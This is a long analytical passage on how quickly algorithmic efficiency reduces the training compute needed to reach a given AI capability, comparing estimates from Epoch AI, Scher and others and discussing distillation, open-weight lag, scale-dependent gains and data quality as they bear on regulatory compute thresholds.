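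A much larger dataset points to slower progress on some tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimated a limit that only the best models' scores exceed, then checked whether later models exceeded it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models that did so was within 2% of the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If better methods had cut the compute needed for every task by 10× a year, later models should have exceeded the old limits much more often, except where scores were already close to the maximum. This is a good reason to doubt that one value of r applies to all capabilities.

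The most recent estimate is lower than Ho's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which studies whether AI research could become self-accelerating, combines four published figures into an estimate of about 2.5× a year, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Half the weight goes to a figure based on the falling price of running finished models, which concerns inference compute rather than training compute. The other half is split equally between three training figures, which come from the 2024 language-model study, an older study of image classifiers and the part of the MIT result that doesn't depend on scale. Those three alone average just under 2× a year.

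The narrow range makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source but leaves out the disagreement between sources, whose rates run from 1.1× to 3.2× a year. The calculation also uses the 2024 study's original interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months instead of the wider one. Tadepalli acknowledges that existing estimates of the rate disagree by an order of magnitude and finds that the rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the paper's conclusions.

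The table shows how long the compute needed for a capability would take to fall tenfold under each estimate.

| Estimate | r | Range of r | Tenfold time | Range of tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, language models, updated interval | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 2.1 years | 0.6 to 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) | 1.3 years | 0.6 years to never |
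| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) | 1.8 years | 0.6 to 3.5 years |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 1.0 year | 0.6 to 3.3 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (95%) | 2.5 years | 1.1 to 5.5 years |

The central values of r differ by a factor of four, but they all imply a tenfold time of between one and two and a half years. The estimates differ more on how slow progress could be. A threshold could last five years, but a regulator shouldn't count on it.

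### Which errors matter most

The choice of equation is probably the largest source of error. With the same Rosetta Stone data, changing the equation moves the central estimate from 2.7× to 20×, and Whitfill's correction to the 2024 study would bring r close to 1. A larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because compute and methods would still rise together. Even if we could separate their effects perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the savings are the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the usual equation as misspecified because much of the past progress favoured large training runs.

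The small number of models is another source of uncertainty. The central Rosetta Stone estimate takes its slope from twelve models made by one company, and using only the four LLaMA 3.1 models more than triples the result. Whitfill and colleagues had only two model families. More families, especially from other developers, would help, provided that the models in each family differed only in compute.

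The error from missing post-training data is harder to rank because nobody knows its size. The 2024 study leaves out both the compute used in post-training and the gains from it, so it probably understates progress in models that rely heavily on post-training. Studies that use benchmark scores capture some of the gains but may miss some of the compute, which would make r too high. If post-training compute grew to match pre-training compute over two years and researchers didn't count it, they would overstate r by a factor of about 1.4. This error will grow if developers keep shifting compute to post-training without publishing the amounts.

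Errors in the known compute figures matter less for a long-run rate than for the date on which one capability falls below a threshold. When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, its estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2. An error of that size at one end of a three-year trend puts r off by a factor of 1.3. Errors across many models also partly cancel out. They matter more if developers with unusually efficient methods also disclose the least.

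Training aimed at particular benchmarks seems to be the smallest of the five problems, though the evidence is thin. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with ten on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.12 units would take about twice as much compute. If the whole difference were spurious and had built up over three years, it would have raised r by about a quarter, for example from 4.7× to 6×. The test can't detect training that improves a whole subject, such as mathematics, on both groups of benchmarks. Such gains are real, but they would make r a poor guide to abilities that developers don't train for.

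## How soon is a capability matched with far less training compute?

Researchers can also estimate r without an equation that separates compute from methods. They choose a test score and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that did. They plot these models' training compute, on a logarithmic scale, against release date and estimate r from the slope of a straight line fitted to the points.

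This direct method comes close to measuring the least compute anyone has needed to reproduce a capability, which is what a regulator wants to know. It also counts savings from post-training and from using stronger models as teachers. Its weakness is that each line depends on a handful of the most extreme models in the data.

### Scher's estimates

Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (December 2025) applies the method most fully. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index, which at the time was an average of ten benchmarks calculated by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The main analysis uses only compute estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely", and Scher corrected a few that looked wrong.

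Scher fitted a line at every fifth point on the index. A model counts at every level it reaches, so one that scores 47 counts at 45 and at all eight levels below. The table gives the nine levels used in Scher's headline figure. The last column shows how much r changes when Scher refits the line without one of its models.

| Score reached | Period | Models on the line | r | r with one model removed |
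|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
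| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 16× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |

The rates for three higher levels were 2×, 11× and 6×, but their data cover less than two months, and Scher gave them no weight in the average. Scher used judgement to give the other nine similar weights. The weighted mean of their slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median of all twelve rates is 16×.

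Two rows account for most of the difference between those results. Removing the row for a score of 45 lowers the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×, and also removing the row for a score of 25 lowers it to 17×, almost the same as the median. The median therefore better summarizes what happened at a typical score.

Scher is also cautious about the 60× figure and, after weighing the earlier literature, expects about 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Before the study, Scher had assumed 3×.

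### How much depends on single models

The 30,000× in the last row is an extrapolation. Its line falls about 300-fold in less than seven months, and the annual rate assumes that it keeps falling at the same speed for another five months. Removing Grok 3, the wasteful first model discussed earlier, still gives 3,300× a year.

After removing a model, Scher identifies the record-setters again, because another model can take its place on the line. The row for a score of 10 fails this test badly because it has only three models, and r can take almost any value depending on which one is removed. The rows for 15 and 20 are much less sensitive to removing a model because they cover more than two years.

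A single outlier in each row can't explain the overall result. If every row took its slowest value from the last column, the weighted mean would still be about 22× a year, and the median of the nine rows would be 9×. But the rows share models, so one bad compute estimate can distort several of them. The first four rows all start with GPT-4, and the rows for scores of 30 to 45 all end on the same day in September 2025, apparently with the same model.

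GPT-4 is also a poor starting point for the lowest scores. It scored 21.5, so it was probably the first model to reach 20, but weaker models had already reached 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3, but Scher had no compute estimate for it. Starting from a model trained with less compute would make the lines for the lowest scores less steep. The row for a score of 20, at 9× a year, is therefore probably the most trustworthy in the table. It has the most models, covers 28 months and probably starts with the first model to reach that score.

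Errors in the compute estimates tend to push r up. The method picks the model with the lowest estimate, so it favours models whose compute is underestimated. As more models come out, the lowest estimate will tend to fall even if training methods don't improve. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that used a lot of compute for their ability. Scher removed both and got a weighted mean of 44× and an unchanged median of 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim but pointed out that removing two models out of about 80 had still changed the mean considerably.

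The commenter also thought that such widely scattered results showed that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that the scatter shows only that nobody should trust an exact number, and that most of the results are well above 3×. This reply is too generous to the mean, but the median holds up under most of the changes Scher tried. It is 13× with only the "confident" compute estimates and 17× with only models released since July 2024. It rises to 70× when Scher includes every compute estimate, mainly because Grok 4 then enters at the highest levels and produces annual rates in the millions and beyond.

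Ho and colleagues had used nearly the same method in an appendix to their Rosetta Stone paper. They sorted models into overlapping bands of capability and fitted a line wherever at least three models had successively lowered the compute needed. In the ten bands that met this condition, the compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10× and a geometric mean of 15×. Unlike Scher's levels, each band has an upper limit, so a model that exceeds it is left out even if it used little compute, which can hide some progress.

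The two studies differ on where progress is fastest. In the Rosetta Stone data, the extreme rates are in the middle capability bands and the top bands show only 2× a year, whereas Scher's most extreme rate is near the top. Real differences between capability levels should look similar in both studies, so much of the variation is probably noise. The two studies' medians are close, but both use Epoch AI's compute estimates, so this isn't independent confirmation.

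### Cheaper on the test or cheaper in general

Even with perfect compute figures, a later model could match an earlier one's score without matching its abilities. The commenter's reasons were that developers of later models are more likely to have trained for these benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations.

The choice of benchmarks also makes it easier for a small newer model to match GPT-4. The index included recent tests of tool use, which hardly any developer trained for in 2023, so GPT-4 scores low compared with newer models. Scher defends the choice by arguing that people care about the tasks they use AI for now. That is reasonable for forecasting the cost of a useful product, but less so for a threshold meant to catch dangerous abilities.

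The two disagreed more about reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Scher tested each one at its highest setting and ignored the extra inference compute. Scher considers learning to reason an improvement in method like any other, and thinks the extra inference usually costs little. In one paper Scher cites, language models were used to develop working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter replied that training compute is no longer a good measure of cost once a model can make up for less training with more inference, and that the cost of inference does matter on economically useful tasks.

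Scher's argument is stronger when it comes to thresholds, because a model that can do something dangerous for $24 has the capability, however much of the work happens after training. But the switch to reasoning could only happen once, so if it produced much of the rapid catch-up in 2025, that rate may not continue.

### Two forecasts and a changed index

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher gives its index score as 65.9. Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth, with a range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The two disagree about the method, but their central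 forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6.

Nobody can settle these forecasts as written, because the index has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in January 2026, and the index had reached version 4.3 by the deadline. The current version, 5.0.1, contains none of the ten original tests in its original form. Artificial Analysis has also stopped reporting three of them, so nobody can simply look up new models' scores on the old index.

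Scores from different versions aren't comparable. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* both repost Artificial Analysis data, but the first lists a score of 32.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the second lists 25.4 for the same model.

The starting score of 65.9 may be wrong too. LLMBase also lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's results on the ten original tests, and their simple average is 57. If 57 is correct, the forecasts are for a higher score than the model achieved.

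Epoch AI's capability index allows a rough substitute check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*. In February 2026, five months after that model's release, Alibaba released a much smaller model that also scores 144, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. "35B-A3B" means that the model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count in the formula for training compute. On the Artificial Analysis index, Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* gives the openly released version 37.1, which is higher than DeepSeek's 32.9.

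Epoch AI gives no training compute for this model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two Alibaba models compared earlier, has about the same number of active parameters, and Scher estimates its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If Alibaba used the same amount for this model, it matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about a fifth of the compute. That fraction is within both forecasters' ranges but above both central forecasts, and other developers had seven more months to lower it. If Alibaba used over 30% or so more than 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the fraction would be outside the commenter's range but still within Scher's.

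The small Alibaba model doesn't match the larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at everything. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated business, DeepSeek's model ended with $1,034 and Alibaba's with $463. DeepSeek's model also has a clearly higher coding rating in Text Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

### Comparing models in pairs

Comparing two models shows what a catch-up involves more plainly than a fitted line does. The pairs below come from different sources and were compared on different tests. Most of the dates and compute figures for 2025 and 2026 are from a table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of open models.

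| Earlier model | Later model | Months between them | Fall in training compute | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 | 11× | 46× |
| Llama 3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 10× | 250× |
| OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 | 10× | 26× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 3 | 8× | 4,000× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12 | 42× (assumed) | 42× |
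| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 11× | 170× |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 7 | 86× | 3,100× |

The two Qwen models have the best-documented difference in compute. Scher estimates that Alibaba used 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B (6 × 72 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens, plus 10% for post-training). The newer model needed about an eleventh of that, which gives a slightly higher r than the rounded figure of 40 quoted earlier. It also produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, which cost $38 to run by Scher's estimate, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, though, because Scher found the two models very close even before post-training.

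DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran both on four benchmarks from that period, and DeepSeek-V3 got a combined score of 94 to Llama's 86. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used a tenth of Llama's training compute. It also used less chip time. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.8 million on the more powerful H100 for Llama. Josephson attributes the saving to a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic for part of the calculation. Such changes can reduce chip hours without reducing the number of operations, so chip hours are only a rough check on FLOP.

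An r of 250× would still be a bad description of that period, because Meta had used more compute than it needed and five months is too short to annualise. The same problem affects the two matches with Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, between Grok 4 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150. These gaps are well within the index's margins of error, but the compute figures for both earlier models are speculative. The figure for o1 is also speculative. It comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with less compute can compete, and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

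Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better starting point for a 2026 comparison. Its training wasn't unusually inefficient, and Epoch AI rates its estimate of the compute used, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, as likely. DeepSeek matched Claude's score within three months, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By February 2026, exactly a year after Claude's release, Qwen 3.5 Flash had scored slightly higher. If it used 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute needed to match Claude's score fell about 42-fold in a year. If it used three times as much, the fall was still about 14-fold.

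Most of the drop in training compute happened in the first three months. After that, the larger Chinese developers used their efficiency gains to build better models rather than to reduce compute. DeepSeek's flagship used 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in May 2025 and 4.2 × 10^24 in December, while its score rose from 142 to 146. All of these runs were below the EU threshold.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI models mentioned earlier, instead show how much performance improved at a fixed compute budget. Converting that improvement into r requires estimating how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach the newer model's score. Ho's 2× to 5× a year depends on that extrapolation. Measuring the rate directly would require a model trained with the newer methods to be just good enough to match GPT-3, and developers have little reason to build one.

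Comparing pairs of models also overstates the rate, because people notice quick catch-ups and tend to compare those. The median rates of 10× and 16× avoid some of that selection, as does the rate of 9× a year measured from GPT-4 over more than two years. The direct evidence seems to support a rate of about 10× a year, with the required compute falling faster in the first year after a capability appears.

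### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is one reason the first part of a catch-up can be so quick. In its strict form, the student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. In the looser form, a developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce its answers, often including the reasoning that led to them. The student gets worked solutions that the teacher's developer obtained through expensive trial and error.

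The extra training can take very little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the usual formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. The student still needs its own pre-training, which takes far more compute.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. R1 scored 97% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and 72% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94% and 62%. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on MATH but 34% on GPQA. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, so the gain depends heavily on the subject.

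The essay estimates, on thin evidence, that distillation reduces the training compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, probably by less than a factor of ten. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. The essay also warns that distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Copying a teacher's answers also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts.

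Researchers usually leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total, and the EU's guidelines, as described earlier, allow this. One practical reason is that a teacher can have hundreds of students, and adding its full training run to each would count the same operations hundreds of times. Another is that the student's developer may not know how much compute a closed teacher used. Outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. Ho and colleagues, for example, suspect that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

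Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models when estimating r. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis to isolate what a model's own training run contributes. Scher included them because developers will use whatever models exist to train the next ones. Scher's choice is the right one for measuring coverage, because a distilled model can be just as dangerous as any other model with the same abilities. In the Rosetta Stone data, including distilled models made little difference, changing the central estimate from about 6× to 5× a year.

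Another of Scher's readers found distillation reassuring because, if low-compute models depend on teachers trained with far more compute, someone still has to complete a large training run first, and a threshold covers that run. This helps a regulator who wants early warning of a new capability, but the distilled models still fall below the threshold. Leading developers have some control over how quickly such models catch up, because they can restrict access to their best models. However, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI's essay suggests that MiniMax alone could have collected about 100 billion tokens.

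### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, according to its analysis published in May. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

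Open models lag further behind in some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model. In the current period, which they say began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one open model passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and another passed GPT-5.2 after 6. They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each new period as in the one before. Three periods are limited evidence for this, and the average lag measured by Epoch AI has grown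 slightly. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although the open model Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

These lags don't measure how much compute the open models needed. An open developer can catch up in four months by using better methods, by distilling a closed model or by using as much compute as the leader did. If an open model matches a closed one after four months with a tenth of the compute, the implied r is 10^3, or 1,000× a year. If it used the same compute, the match is no evidence of efficiency progress.

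Release dates also distort the lag. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, so a rival that matched it four months after release would have done so almost a year after GPT-4 was trained. The lag also depends on which models developers choose to open. If Meta or Alibaba stopped publishing the parameters of its best models, the measured lag could grow even while the compute needed to match the leaders kept falling.

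## Do efficiency gains reach small training runs as well as large ones?

Most of the rates so far are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in every training run. But some gains are scale-dependent, meaning their size changes with the amount of training compute.

### How a gain can grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write this gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a given performance with C FLOP, the new method needs only C / f(C). For a scale-independent method, f(C) is the same at every C.

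Suppose two methods, one old and one new, reach the same loss with 10^18 FLOP, where loss means only the part that training can still remove. Halving that loss takes 100 times more compute with the old method and 50 times more with the new one.

| Loss | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^18 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP | 1× |
| 2 | 10^20 FLOP | 5 × 10^19 FLOP | 2× |
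| 1 | 10^22 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 4× |
| 0.5 | 10^24 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP | 8× |

On a graph of loss against compute with logarithmic axes, each method's results form a straight line. The new method's line is steeper, so the gap between them widens as compute grows. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−α′) with the new one, the efficiency gain f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′). When the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant.

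If a developer adopts the new method and then buys more compute, the measured gain over the old method rises from 1× in the first row of the table to 8× in the last, without any further invention.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

The 2024 study of language models implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain that figure. They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.4, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) by 1.7, and a change in how the network rescales its internal values by 1.9. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments made almost no difference.

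These gains didn't multiply. The separate measurements implied that undoing four improvements together would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.6, but the actual reduction was only a factor of 1.3. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Measuring improvements one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

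The full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer made training 7.9× more efficient at this scale. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older network design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a Transformer compares many tokens directly. Multiplying by estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) gives a total gain of 76×, or about 1.5× a year over eleven years.

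To see whether larger runs gained more, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Removable loss fell with training compute C as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, so halving it takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM but only 1,700 times as much for a Transformer. The Transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9× at a fairly high loss to 29× at a lower one, which takes a larger run to reach. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements appear to help small and large runs about equally.

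The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how compute was divided between model size and data. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that parameters and data should grow about equally. According to the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, the two recipes are equally efficient at about 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla recipe is 3.7 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same formula gives about 46 times at 10^25 FLOP.

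The long-run trend for notable models reached a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023. The efficiency gains extrapolated to that budget are 352× from the move from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's recipe, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

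Even the largest experiments used only around 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula, so the estimate extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, gives totals ranging from 485× to 35,860×. The annual rate varies less, from 1.8× to 2.6×. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930×, about twice the current one, but the annual rate it implies is 2.2×, compared with 2.1× for the current total.

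The LSTM's slope may also look worse than it should because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. The size of the total efficiency gain to be explained is also uncertain. At the 2024 study's halving time of eight months, efficiency would have improved by more than 90,000× in eleven years, while a 22,000× gain would have taken nine and a half years.

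### The rate depends on the starting point

Scale-dependent gains also make rates of progress hard to interpret, because the rate depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero. The models are the same in both comparisons and improve because they use more compute, but measuring against the LSTM counts part of that improvement as progress in method.

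This matters for thresholds because their coverage depends on how much compute a fixed capability requires. In the example with two methods, reaching a loss of 1 takes 10^22 FLOP before the new method arrives and 2.5 × 10^21 afterwards, a one-time fourfold reduction. Larger runs later raise the measured gain to 8×, but they don't further reduce the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.

GPT-4 and the other early models near 10^25 FLOP were already Transformers, so the largest gain in the 3,360× can't have reduced the compute needed to match their capabilities. The Chinchilla correction also came before GPT-4's release. If the compute needed to match GPT-4's score fell about 9× a year from 2023 to 2025, as the direct measurements suggest, other improvements must have caused the drop.

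### Newer methods at larger scales

Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few of their parts (the experts) for each token, may help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a flat 2×, based on earlier comparisons, but Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that it grows with compute. They predicted a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

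Those two runs used about 5 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, so they were much closer to the legal thresholds than the LSTM experiments were. If the gain keeps growing, the 2× figure understates both recent progress and its dependence on scale.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which show most of their benefit in large runs. From published results, they estimate gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements they reviewed each gave a gain of less than 2×. They then tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2. In the results of these tests, a figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

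| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescales internal values) | 1.84× | 1.42× | independent |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× | independent |
| Both, plus faster attention code | 3.48× | 1.80× | independent |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× | dependent |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer tokens) | 0.52× | 0.96× | dependent |

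The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as the researchers expected. But the combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, which doesn't fit that label. The figures for the larger model also appear to contain an error. With both attention methods, it reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the researchers' definition. Results from two small models, trained for a twelfth of the steps of a full run, can't show how a method behaves at 10^25 FLOP.

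Measurements can differ even for a single method, such as Muon, a newer optimiser that several Chinese developers use. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser needs 48% to 52% of the compute of AdamW, the usual choice, and that this saving improves only slightly in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a gain of only about 10% for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version of Muon gained 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training.

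### Better data

None of these methods changes the training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most so-called algorithmic progress comes from better data. His example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text written to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge suggested testing this by training an old design and a new one, each on old data and on new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

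In September 2026, researchers published an experiment very close to this. They took one publicly documented training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute. Switching from the GPT-2 recipe of 2019 to the OLMo 2 recipe of 2025 had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

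Over six years, the gain was 12.0× from data, or 1.51× a year, and 3.7× from recipes, or 1.24× a year. Multiplied, these would give 44×, or 1.9× a year. But when the researchers changed both together, they measured only 1.57× a year, or 15× in total. That is hardly more than the gain from data alone, even though they describe the two as mostly independent. As in the ablations, multiplying separate gains overstates progress. At 1.57× a year, the compute needed falls tenfold in 5.1 years.

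How the efficiency gains divide between data and recipes depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 collection of web pages, probably because the tests measure knowledge of ordinary English prose. The experiment also left out synthetic data and material written by experts, on which leading developers now spend heavily.

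Part of the efficiency gain from better data may shrink in larger runs. Much of the improvement in public datasets comes from filtering out more low-quality pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of the web, with and without five common filters. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when trained for enough passes through the text. Larger models seem able to learn from low-quality text without it interfering with what they learn from the rest.

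Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would beat using one standard set of filters only at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the largest known training run, so filtering still helps today's models. But the best filter loosens at much smaller scales. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), small runs did best with only the top 3% of documents, while the fitted trends imply that the top 10% to 30% would be best at 10^23 FLOP, depending on the collection. The 12× gain measured at 10^19 FLOP may therefore overstate the gain from the same filtering near 10^25 FLOP.

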